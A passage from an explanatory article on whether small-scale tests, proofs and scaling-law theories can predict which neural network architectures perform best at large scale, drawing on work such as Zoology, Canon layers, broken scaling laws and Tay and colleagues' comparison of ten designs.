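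*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) makes this precise by showing that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, provided that the number of bits used for each number inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of steps, however long the input, if enough simple components work in parallel. Theorists widely believe that tracking the cups is outside this class, but nobody has proved it.

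*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that common state-space models, including Mamba and an earlier design called S4, have similar limits to transformers, even though they update a memory one token after another. Their update rules are simple enough that a computer can combine many updates in blocks, much as one can add up a long column of figures in sections. That makes them quick to train, but it also means that they don't perform a long chain of dependent steps. In experiments, S4 and Mamba struggled to track changing states. Merrill and colleagues also found that a minimal change to the design let it express and learn such tasks.

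These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, but the number of steps needed for a practical input can be small. Combining the swaps in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. If a transformer could learn to do one round per layer, a few dozen layers would be enough for any list it is likely to receive. A designer therefore can't use these theorems to predict at what length a particular network will fail, or whether it will fail on any text that matters.

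### The best-scaling design has proven limits too

The transformer had a larger scaling exponent than the LSTM when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two, but someone ranking designs by these proofs in 2017 might well have chosen the LSTM. The fixed-depth limit doesn't apply to an LSTM, because it updates its memory by a more complicated rule that a computer has to apply one token at a time. Jelassi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which LSTMs easily learned to track a small changing value over long texts, while transformers failed to generalise.

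A transformer, unlike an LSTM, can process every position of a training text at once. This parallelism keeps training costs low by keeping large numbers of chips busy, but it also causes the limit. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* concludes that any design developers can scale up massively will probably have similar limits, because large-scale training relies on parallelism. Rejecting every design with a proven limit of this kind would therefore rule out most of the designs that are affordable to train.

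The usual reply is that a language model can write out intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, and the network runs through all its layers again to produce the next one. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of working can carry out up to 32,000 layers of computation in sequence. In the cup problem, it could write down the arrangement after each swap, so each step would require only the latest arrangement and the next swap. In Part 4.1 of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) notes that with written steps, a model can follow a chain of k links by looking up one link at a time.

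The reply is convincing about the number of steps, but the model has to write its working one token after another, so the sequential computation that developers avoided in training returns when the model runs. Written steps also replace a long computation with many small lookups in earlier text. Transformers do such lookups well, but a fixed-memory model may do them badly enough to lose the benefit of the extra steps.

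### Tracing a loss gap to one skill

Proofs establish what a design can represent, but most designs under consideration can represent the tasks that matter to their developers. They differ in how quickly they learn those tasks. To compare them on this, designers use artificial tasks, training small models on generated examples of a single skill to see which designs learn it.

Such tasks help predict how well language models will perform only if the skill they test affects how well models predict real text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) showed that one such skill does. They trained 17 language models of five designs, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and compared full attention with gated convolutions. A gated convolution mixes in information from earlier positions using weights that depend on how far back each position is, then multiplies the result by other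 numbers computed from the text. It takes less compute than attention on long texts. Arora and colleagues found that gated convolutions were worse than attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity (the exponential of the loss), although earlier work had suggested that they matched it in quality.

They then looked for the tokens responsible for the gap. If a text mentions "Tim Rice" and later has "Tim" again, a model can predict "Rice" by recalling the earlier pair. They marked every token that completed a pair already seen in the text, leaving out pairs so common in the training data that a model could have memorised them. The marked tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average.

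In one comparison, a gated convolution called Hyena had a loss of 1.61 on the marked tokens, while a transformer had 0.77. Those tokens were 6.4% of the total, so the difference adds about 0.05 to Hyena's overall loss, which accounts for the whole gap between Hyena's 2.45 and the transformer's 2.40. Even with 1.4 billion parameters, a Hyena model did worse on the marked tokens than a transformer with 70 million.

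This result was surprising because gated convolutions had passed earlier artificial tests of recall. Each text in those tests contained one question, always at the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, with a large vocabulary. A filter whose weights are fixed after training can't easily fetch the right token when the distance keeps changing. Arora and colleagues therefore wrote a harder task with many questions per text and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Two-layer transformers with a width of 64 solved it at every text length tested, up to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions reached 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the number of tokens in the text.

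They wrote the harder task after finding the gap, so its match with the gap isn't a successful prediction. Their repair experiment is stronger evidence. They added attention to three layers of a gated convolution model with about 360 million parameters, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity on the marked tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to the transformer's 1.98. When they added the same attention at random tokens instead, perplexity was 6.17. Recall was therefore a cause of the gap, not just correlated with it.

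With attention at every token in those three layers, the hybrid had a lower overall perplexity than the transformer (8.59 against 9.44) and used 18% fewer operations. No one could have predicted this from the recall task, since the transformer had already solved it.

### From small scores to larger runs

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, tried to turn small tasks into a general forecasting method. Their hypothesis was that a design performs well because it handles a range of simple operations on tokens efficiently. They chose six tasks:

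- recalling the value paired with a key earlier in the text
- recalling when keys and values span several tokens
- recalling with irrelevant tokens in between
- copying selected tokens in order
- compressing a sequence into a single token
- memorising fixed pairs during training

They tested 21 designs as two-block networks that took minutes to train. They gave the fixed-memory designs equal amounts of memory, varied the difficulty of each task, and tuned the learning rate for each design. Hybrids that alternated different kinds of layer scored 8.1% higher on average than designs with a single kind.

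They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. At every compute budget they examined, designs with better average scores on the small tasks tended to have lower perplexity, and the best hybrids had up to 20% lower perplexity than the strongest existing designs for the same compute. This is impressive for tasks that take only a few minutes of training, though the evidence is narrower than it first appears.

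Scores on the small tasks correlated most clearly with performance in larger models across a handful of successively improved versions of Hyena. The correlation was noisier across different classes of design, where a designer most needs help. Scores on the memorisation task didn't correlate with performance in the larger models at all, and Poli and colleagues suggest this is because all the designs did about equally well on it.

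The ranking also changed with the data. When the models read text as single bytes instead of words and word pieces, the transformer did worse than all the alternatives tested, including those without any attention. Each design has only one set of scores on the small tasks, so those scores can't predict both rankings.

Poli and colleagues compared task scores with perplexity at given compute budgets, not with scaling exponents. Their main comparison used 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, about 1/30,000 of the compute used to train Chinchilla. The scores may well show which design is ahead at that budget, but they don't show whether another design overtakes it at a larger one.

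### Predictions tested at 8 billion parameters

The most extensive test so far is in the two papers by Allen-Zhu, who did this work at Meta. In the 2025 paper he argued that language models of the size most academics can afford, around 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, are a poor way to compare designs. Changing only the random starting values or the order of the data can move benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points, which is as large as most reported differences. He instead trained models of up to about 100 million parameters on five artificial tasks. The tasks measure how many links a model can follow, how many dependencies it can handle at once, how many facts it can store, how well it can calculate with stored facts, and how well it learns nested grammatical structure.

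These tests led him to Canon layers, which give each position direct access to its neighbours. If h_t is the list of numbers at position t, the layer computes

h'_t = h_t + w₀·h_t + w₁·h_(t−1) + w₂·h_(t−2) + w₃·h_(t−3)

where training sets the weights w. The layers add less than 0.2% to the number of parameters, yet they let transformers follow chains two to four times as long. Allen-Zhu thinks they do this by speeding up learning, and he expects that an ordinary transformer could eventually reach similar accuracy with unlimited training. A proof about what each design can represent would therefore not have distinguished them.

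He also tested three fixed-memory designs. Gated linear attention fades its old memory and adds new information. Gated DeltaNet first checks what its memory already returns for an item and stores only the correction. The third, Mamba2, is a successor to Mamba. With Canon layers, fixed-memory models stored about 40% more facts than transformers, but transformers could follow chains two to four times as long.

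The 2026 paper tested the predictions in 64 runs, which trained models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens. A run at the largest size cost about $100,000.

| Finding on the artificial tasks | 1.3B parameters, 100B tokens | 1.3–8B parameters, 1–2T tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | no clear gain | gain in every matched comparison |
| Canon layers help gated linear attention most, then Gated DeltaNet, then Mamba2 | not visible | true of training loss, but not of benchmark scores at 3B |
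| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | within noise | true of the benchmark average at all three sizes |
| Fixed-memory models are worse at finding information in a text | visible, but less convincing | clear at all three sizes |
| Fixed-memory models are slower to learn to follow several links | all models fail | almost all models still guess |

Allen-Zhu counts the second prediction as confirmed at every size, but in his own results at 3 billion parameters, Canon layers raised Mamba2's benchmark average by 1.2 points and Gated DeltaNet's by only 0.5. At 1.3 billion parameters, they lowered Mamba2's score on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving, by 2 to 3 points over the second half of training.

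The last prediction remains untested. The large runs used a two-step question, in which the text gives three people's birth years and then states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. Guessing scores 33%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage with 500 tokens of unrelated text. If no design has learned a skill, the comparison can't show which would learn it faster. This is a good reason to use artificial tasks, which supply enough examples of the skill for differences to appear, but it also leaves the prediction without support from ordinary text.

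This is a good record for experiments that cost 100 to 1,000 times less per run. Still, Allen-Zhu invented the tasks and the Canon layers, made the predictions, and judged the outcome. He also added the Gated DeltaNet experiments in a later version of the 2025 paper, and the current version already mentions preliminary results from the larger runs, so some of the predictions may not have come before the results. He has published the code and results, so others can check them.

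### Why failing a test tells more than passing it

Gated convolutions solved the early recall tests perfectly, then fell behind on real text because of recall, which is the clearest failed prediction in this literature. A popular test of long texts has the same flaw. In this test, a model reads a long text containing one odd sentence, such as one giving a "special magic number", and must recall it afterwards. In the 2026 runs, all 24 models that Allen-Zhu compared scored above 99% on this test at 500 tokens, yet some fixed-memory models managed only about 72% on the birth-year test at the same length. The magic-number test is easier because the odd sentence stands out, so a model can easily identify what to store.

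Passing an artificial task shows only that a design can learn one version of a skill, perhaps an easier version than real text requires. A failure is more informative if the task is simple, the models had enough examples and tuning, and real text depends on the skill. A failure also suggests what to change, as with the three attention layers in the *Zoology* experiment. But it doesn't show that the design will do badly overall. In almost every comparison, the fixed-memory models that lost track of birth years matched or beat transformers on the average of 13 standard benchmarks.

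Small tasks also can't show how an advantage will change with size, and this is the main obstacle to using them to predict scaling. Canon layers improved both transformers and gated linear attention on the artificial tasks. Allen-Zhu then measured how much less text each needed, with Canon layers, to reach the MMLU score it had reached without them:

| Parameters | Transformer | Gated linear attention |
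|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 25% less | 62% less |
| 3B | 32% less | 40% less |
| 8B | 28% less | 24% less |

The saving stayed about the same for transformers but shrank quickly for gated linear attention. Three sizes are too few to fit a trend, and results on the small tasks had not indicated that the two would differ. Developers have also reported weaknesses in hybrid models that appeared only at large scale. A designer who has ruled out the known weaknesses still has to find out how the loss falls as the model grows.

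## Theories of scaling, and why a foolproof rule is unlikely

Theorists have tried to explain what determines the scaling exponent, which describes how fast loss falls with scale. A designer mostly needs to know whether the exponent depends on the data or on the structure. If it depends only on the data, a better structure gives just a constant head start, and the better of two designs in small runs should stay ahead in large ones unless their irreducible losses differ. If structure can change the exponent, a lead in small runs can grow, shrink or reverse as compute increases.

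### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived the exponent from the data's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways the examples vary. Photographs of a clock may have a million pixels each, but if only the time and the brightness change between them, their intrinsic dimension is two.

Suppose a network has to learn a smooth function of d numbers, each between 0 and 1. It can divide the space of inputs into small cubes of side s and use a straight-line approximation inside each one. Filling the space takes s^(-d) cubes. Over a distance s, a straight line misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. If the number of cubes grows in step with the number of parameters N, then s is proportional to N^(-1/d), and

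loss ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(-4/d)

So the exponent is about 4/d. With d = 8, the exponent is 0.5, and halving the loss takes four times as many parameters. With d = 16, it is 0.25, and halving the loss takes sixteen times as many.

To test this, Sharma and Kaplan generated random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring examples in the students' last layer, and the estimates were close to 4 divided by the measured exponent. The formula also fitted a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

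The theory did much worse on language. The exponent for language models was about 0.076, which implies a dimension of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a GPT-2 model. The theory allows this, because 4/d is a lower bound on the exponent, and networks can learn functions with special structure faster. But someone who used the bound as a forecast would have expected halving the loss to take about six million times as many parameters, while the observed exponent implies about nine thousand times as many.

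In one experiment, Sharma and Kaplan added together the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. The students' exponent matched the dimension of the larger part rather than the total, presumably because the students learned the two parts separately. A design that makes this separation easier might therefore scale better. Sharma and Kaplan expect architecture to affect the exponent only by changing d, and they think it usually changes d very little. They cite Kaplan and colleagues' finding that LSTMs and transformers scaled similarly, but Gundlach and colleagues later fitted clearly different exponents for the two.

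### Which resource is scarce

The cube argument assumes unlimited data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) considers both data and parameters and distinguishes two kinds of scaling for each. In resolution-limited scaling, the growing resource is the scarce one, and the exponent depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, as above. In variance-limited scaling, the other resource is scarce. The loss approaches a level that the scarce resource determines, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the growing resource, so the exponent is 1 for any design.

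Resolution-limited and variance-limited scaling usually occur together. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that the scarce resource has the resolution-limited exponent, while the plentiful one has the variance-limited exponent. For example, the models of molecules in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) had an exponent of about 1 for parameters and 0.54 for data, which suggests that data were the bottleneck and had a dimension of at least 4/0.54, or about 7.4.

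A designer who compares exponents without checking which resource is scarce can misjudge how designs will scale. Two very different designs will both show an exponent of 1 if they have more parameters than their data can use, so the match can't be used to predict how they will scale once data are plentiful. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers the resolution-limited case more relevant in practice, since developers keep increasing both parameters and data.

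### The statistics of language

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts the exponent for the amount of training text from two properties of the text.

The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(-β). A model trained on P tokens sees these links through random noise of about P^(-1/2), so it can detect them only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). More training text lets it use words from further back. Seeing n earlier tokens also brings the unpredictability of the next token closer to its minimum, and the remaining gap shrinks as n^(-γ). Putting the greatest usable distance in place of n gives

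reducible loss ∝ P^(-γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the exponent should be 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, it should be 0.141, so using ten times as much text should remove about 28% of the reducible loss. Both predictions matched the loss curves of small transformers without being fitted to them.

Of these theories, this one comes closest to predicting a language model's exponent from the data, but estimating γ takes a well-trained model, so the prediction can't be made before any training. The experiments tested only links across a few tens of tokens. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, and the paper predicts that shallow networks will fail at this. It suggests that a broad class of deep networks, perhaps including state-space models, may share the same exponent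 and differ only in their coefficients. If so, changing a network's structure would change its exponent only by moving the network into or out of that class.

### Structures that change the exponent

A network can learn only how much weight to give the features it started with, or it can also change those features. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the benefit of changing them depends on how well the starting features suit the task. Learning new features didn't improve the scaling exponent on tasks that were easy for the starting features, but it could on hard ones. In many of their experiments, they could predict a deep network's loss from the features it had before training, although these networks were fitting mathematical functions, not text.

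In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues give the clearest case of an architecture changing the exponent. They generated sequences from a tree of random rules, in which one symbol expands into two, each of those into two more, and so on until there are 16 tokens, and trained models to predict the last token. With 16 symbols and four possible expansions for each, the theory gives an exponent of 1/2 for a transformer and 1 for a convolutional network, and the experimental results matched. A hundred times as many examples cut the transformer's reducible loss to a tenth and the convolutional network's to a hundredth.

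The convolutional network did better because the rules at each level of the tree were the same at every position. It uses the same weights everywhere, so what it learned at one position applied to all the others, while the transformer had to learn the rules separately for each position. But the test was very favourable to the convolutional network, which had one layer for each level of the tree, with each layer reading symbols in exactly the pairs that the rules produced. Nobody has a tree like this for English that could guide a network's design.

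Training also favours some of the many solutions an architecture permits, a tendency researchers call implicit bias. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves*, tracked this bias using a norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's weights, which grows during training. The error fell as the norm to the power −γ₁, and the best norm grew with the number of examples P as P^(γ₂), so the error falls as P^(-γ₁γ₂).

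The product agreed with the directly measured exponent, within fitting accuracy, for three designs on three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, the measured exponents ranged from 0.21 for a transformer to 0.56 for a ResNet (a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers), but on handwritten digits they ranged only from 0.54 to 0.69. Both the data and the structure affected the exponent, and the difference between designs depended on the data. D'Amico and colleagues studied only image classification and didn't vary the size of each network, so their results don't establish whether the same is true of language models.

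### Exponents that neither data nor structure would change

Some recent work suggests that the exponents of language models hardly depend on the details of either. A language model has to represent far more words and concepts than the number of values it keeps for each position (its width), so it lets their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied the effect in a toy model that squeezes many features into m numbers and then reconstructs them.

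When the toy model represented only the most common features, the exponent depended on how quickly the features became rarer. If the i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to i^(-1.2), the loss fell only as m^(-0.2), where m is the number of dimensions in the model. When the model represented all the features by letting them overlap, the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequencies, because many directions packed into m dimensions overlap by about 1/√m and the error grows with the square of the overlap. In four families of open language models, Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width. The 1/m rule fails if the feature frequencies are very uneven.

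Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine this with two related results into one formula:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, m the width, ℓ the number of layers and L₀ the irreducible loss. They attribute the exponent of one-third to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found the same exponent in toy models whenever at least one softmax layer, even in the middle of the network, produced sharply peaked probabilities. With the best split between width, depth and data, the formula gives an exponent of one-sixth for compute, close to the 0.15 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' fit.

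If Liu and Gore are right, most changes to a transformer affect only the coefficients. They expect this even of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. But they call for more verification in what is a position paper, and they fit only transformers, so their results can't show that other designs share the exponents. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) got scaling laws from data without any power-law structure, which supports one part of Liu and Gore's argument. But when they replaced natural language with simpler and simpler imitations, the exponents changed steadily, which raises doubts about another part. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents depend on the data early in training, when a model's predictions are still vague, and settle near one-third later.

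Nobody can yet calculate the exponent of a new design on real text. The tree experiment shows that structure can change the exponent if it matches a regularity in the data. Variants of the transformer may well have similar exponents. If they do, which variant is better depends on the coefficients, and Liu and Gore have no theory that predicts those.

### No structure helps on all data

Better theory might close these gaps, but there are also general arguments that no rule could be foolproof. One is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. Suppose an input consists of two switches, giving four possible inputs, each with the answer "yes" or "no". A learner sees that off-off is "no" and off-on is "yes". There are four ways to fill in the other two answers. The table shows how two learners score on each. One answers "yes" when the second switch is on and "no" when it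 is off, and the other answers "no" to everything it hasn't seen.

| True answer for on-off | True answer for on-on | Goes by second switch | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| no | yes | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| yes | no | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| yes | yes | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Average | | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Across all possible ways of labelling the inputs "yes" or "no", any learner correctly labels half of the inputs it hasn't seen, on average, because each of those inputs is "yes" in exactly half of the possible labellings. This is true however many inputs there are, however many the learner has seen, and however much compute it uses. A structure that helps on some labellings must therefore do equal harm on others, so a rule that recommends a structure without referring to the data can't be right for all data.

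The usual reply is that real data are nothing like an average labelling. Twenty switches give 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a complete list of answers takes 1,048,576 bits, one per input. Most lists have no short description because there are far fewer short descriptions than lists. Fewer than one list in 2^100 can be shortened by more than 100 bits. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over noise, which no one would try to learn. Goldblum and colleagues argue in a 2023 paper that real data are highly compressible and that neural networks of many kinds share a preference for simple patterns. Their paper connects the no free lunch theorem to Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces some data.

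This reply is convincing, so the theorem hardly hinders useful prediction, though it still rules out a foolproof rule about structure alone. A general preference for simplicity also doesn't help much in choosing a design if all the serious candidates have it. In the tree experiment, both networks faced the same simple rules, and one still scaled twice as fast.

### Structure is only one of the causes

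A rule that refers to the data may still omit something important. Liu and colleagues switched their toy model from little superposition to a lot by changing weight decay, an optimiser setting that shrinks the weights during training. This could change the exponent from 0.2 to about 1, even with the same data and architecture. A designer who tested a structure with one setting could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how it scales with another. Scaling also depends on hardware, which determines how much training a given budget buys.

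In principle a rule could take all of these into account, so this argument alone doesn't exclude certainty. But it does limit useful prediction, since the optimiser and chips for a run several years away may not exist yet. Prediction is easier where the causes act separately. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained their transformer with two optimisers, the loss curves had the same slope and differed only by a constant factor in training steps. D'Amico and colleagues also got the same final exponents from two optimisers in their simple convolutional network. If that holds more widely, designers can compare structures under one optimiser and expect the exponents to rank the same way under another.

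### Small runs fit many later curves

Suppose the data, optimiser and hardware are all settled, and a team has measured the loss of a design perfectly at several small sizes. These measurements still fit more than one future. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), describe loss with curves whose exponent changes at one or more breaks. With a single break at compute d, such a curve has the form

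L(C) = E + A·C^(-a)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(-b·f)

Well below the break the exponent is a, and well above it the exponent is a + b. The number f sets how gradual the change is.

The general design from the earlier crossover example has a loss of 1.7 + 2.0·c^(-0.15) at c times the compute of the smallest run. Another invented design has the same curve except for a break at c = 100,000, after which the exponent drops to 0.05 (b = −0.10, with f = 0.2).

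| Compute c | No break | Break at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 1,000 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 100,000 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.88 | 1.98 |

Up to c = 1,000, the two losses differ by about a trillionth, far less than anyone could measure. At c = 10 million, the second design needs more than twenty times as much compute as the first to reach the same loss. Random measurement error makes forecasting even harder, but the problem would remain without it.

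Something similar happened in the tree experiments, where Cagnetta and colleagues also trained a network with the convolutional network's local connections but no weight sharing between positions. For the first two stages of learning, its loss fell almost exactly like the convolutional network's. From the third stage on, the network fell behind and then followed the transformer's curve, apart from a constant factor. Anyone who had stopped after two stages would have concluded that weight sharing made no difference, when it was the main cause of the convolutional network's better exponent.

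There are also theoretical reasons to expect breaks. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that data might vary a lot in some directions and only slightly in others. A small network could ignore the slight variation, but a large one would eventually have to learn it to improve further. If learning it raised the data's effective dimension from 8 to 16, the scaling exponent would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

Breaks in a scaling curve have causes, and designers can look for some of them. A known memory limit, a shortage of data or a skill that no small model has learned is a reason to distrust a straight extrapolation. A curve that has been straight over a millionfold range of compute is also better evidence than one that has been straight over a hundredfold range. But a curve can still break for a reason nobody has thought of. Of the arguments against a foolproof rule, this one most limits useful prediction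 as well as certainty, and it matters more the further a forecast goes beyond the largest run.

### Questions that mathematics leaves open

*Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David et al., 2019) proved that the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle whether a certain learning problem has a solution. The learner sees a sample of numbers between 0 and 1, drawn from an unknown distribution concentrated on finitely many points, and must name a finite set of numbers that contains most of the probability. Some infinite sets are larger than others, and whether any learner can do this reliably depends on how large the set of real numbers is, which the axioms don't determine.

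This rules out a general method for deciding which conceivable learning problems have solutions. But the proof needs infinitely many numbers of unlimited precision and lets the learner be any mathematical function, including one that no computer could calculate, which is far from practical design. A computer can store only finitely many different numbers, so a learner could solve the problem by listing them all. The theorem is also about whether learning is possible at all, while designers want to know how quickly the loss will fall. It gives them no reason to doubt a forecast for a language model.

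### What a fallible rule is worth

A rule can be worth using even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose a developer has to choose between two designs for a $100 million training run, and one needs twice as much compute to reach the same loss. Choosing the worse design wastes the equivalent of $50 million. Choosing by coin toss would waste $25 million on average, and a rule that is right four times out of five would waste $10 million. The developer could therefore spend up to $15 million on the small runs the rule requires and do no worse on average than with a coin toss.

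The calculation depends on the figure of four out of five, which no current theory can supply. Researchers have to estimate it by counting how often the rule has picked the better design on similar data and over a similar increase in compute.

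## Comparisons of architectures across sizes

Measuring how often a small test picks the design that is better at scale requires training rival designs on the same data at several sizes. Some early work of this kind suggested that the choice of design hardly affects the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues list a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues among those that found little change in exponents across architectures or optimisers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's loss barely depended on whether it was deep or wide, but that large transformers had a lower loss than large LSTMs, which couldn't match them at predicting tokens late in a text. Droppo and Elibol reported in 2021 that transformers' loss fell faster with scale than LSTMs' in speech models.

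In the same year, Narang and colleagues asked whether modifications to the transformer still help in other implementations and applications. Tay and colleagues tested two modifications that had done well in that study, along with a range of other designs, at different sizes.

### A hundred models of ten designs

Tay and colleagues trained over 100 models of ten designs (by their count), with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Every model trained for 2^19 steps, or 524,288, on the same English web text. It then trained for another 100,000 steps on a mixture of language tests, which included a set of comprehension tasks called SuperGLUE. The sizes run from "tiny" to "XL", which for the ordinary transformer means 16 million to 2.9 billion parameters. These are the losses for six of the designs:

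| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

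The mixture of softmaxes changes only the transformer's output layer. An automated search produced the Evolved Transformer, which combines attention with convolution. The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model. Lightweight convolution replaces attention with a filter over nearby tokens.

Lightweight convolution almost tied with the transformer at the tiny size. At XL, its loss was 1.75, the same as the base transformer's, although it used nearly seven times as many operations as that smaller model. From base to large, Performer's loss fell by only 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the transformer. Unlike lightweight convolution, Performer was behind at every size, so nobody would have chosen it for its quality in small-scale tests. The experiment also barely tested Performer's strength, which is processing long texts with less compute. The large Performer needed only 4% fewer operations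 than the large transformer, so the experiment mostly measured how much linear attention reduces quality.

The Evolved Transformer is the best-known case of an architecture's ranking reversing with size. On SuperGLUE, it scored 57.1 to the transformer's 56.9 at the tiny size, but 78.3 to the transformer's 81.5 at XL. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, it was already four points behind at the tiny size.

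Comparing the losses of all the designs at their smallest and largest sizes shows roughly how well small tests predict large ones. Five designs beat the transformer at the smallest size, though two of them led by only 0.01 or 0.02, which is close enough to treat as a tie. At the largest size tested, only the mixture of softmaxes was still ahead, and its XL model used 75% more operations than the transformer's. Six other designs trailed the transformer at the smallest size, and all six still trailed at the largest. In this collection, small tests reliably identified designs that would trail at the largest size but were a poor guide to which would lead.

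Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each design's results against compute. The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54, compared with 0.43 for the mixture of softmaxes, 0.32 for lightweight convolution and 0.25 for Performer. The fits leave out the irreducible loss, so these slopes are not scaling exponents in the sense used here. The mixture of softmaxes had a shallower slope than the transformer but a lower loss at every size, so the slopes also don't show which design is better.

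Loss was a poor guide to performance on language tests when the designs differed a lot. Three models reached a loss of 1.61:

| Model | Loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, large | 1.61 | 78.3 |
| Funnel Transformer, XL | 1.61 | 68.0 |
| MLP-Mixer, XL | 1.61 | 58.9 |

The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers, and MLP-Mixer replaces attention in the encoder with a simpler way of mixing tokens. Tay and colleagues suggest that SuperGLUE tasks often require a model to relate one part of the input to another, which convolutions are poorly suited to doing. A developer who compares these designs by loss alone could therefore choose one that is much worse at the tasks people want it for.

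### Which reversals the set-up may have caused

Every model trained for the same number of steps, even though an XL transformer had about 180 times as many parameters as a tiny one. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that training text should grow in proportion to parameters, the largest models were undertrained relative to the smallest, so a design that needs more text to show its benefits could look as if it had stopped scaling.

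Size labels can also mislead, because models with the same label can use different amounts of compute. Measured by label, the Switch Transformer's lead over the transformer shrinks from 0.46 at tiny to 0.05 at large. But the tiny Switch model used 2.7 times as many operations as the tiny transformer, while the large one used a third fewer than its counterpart. Interpolating between the transformers to match operations gives a lead of about 0.06 at tiny and near 0.1 from small to large. Only the XL Switch model then falls behind, and Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled that model in a "pretty sub-optimal way" and that readers should treat it with caution. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on published estimates, treat mixture-of-experts models as giving a constant twofold gain in compute.

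ALBERT, a small-memory transformer that uses the same parameters in every layer, seemed to get worse as it grew, with its SuperGLUE score falling from 62.0 to 54.1. The version tested also shared parameters between the encoder and the decoder, which Tay and colleagues think may partly explain the result. They had trouble enlarging the Universal Transformer too. Repeating its layers more often didn't help, so they made its feed-forward layers far wider. A different way of enlarging it might have given a different scaling curve.

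All the designs used the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule, which closely followed the set-up of T5, an ordinary transformer, and may not have suited the other designs. Individual test scores were also noisy. When one modified transformer grew from base to large, its loss improved from 1.71 to 1.56 but its SuperGLUE score fell from 74.5 to 74.3, then rose to 82.9 at XL. Noise or unsuitable settings could easily explain the Evolved Transformer's deficit of 3.2 points at XL, but they are a much less convincing explanation for why lightweight convolution needed several times the compute to match the transformer.

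Tay and colleagues advised caution about using a design that drastically changes attention for an expensive training run. The advice was reasonable given their evidence, but alternatives to attention that need less compute have improved since then.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

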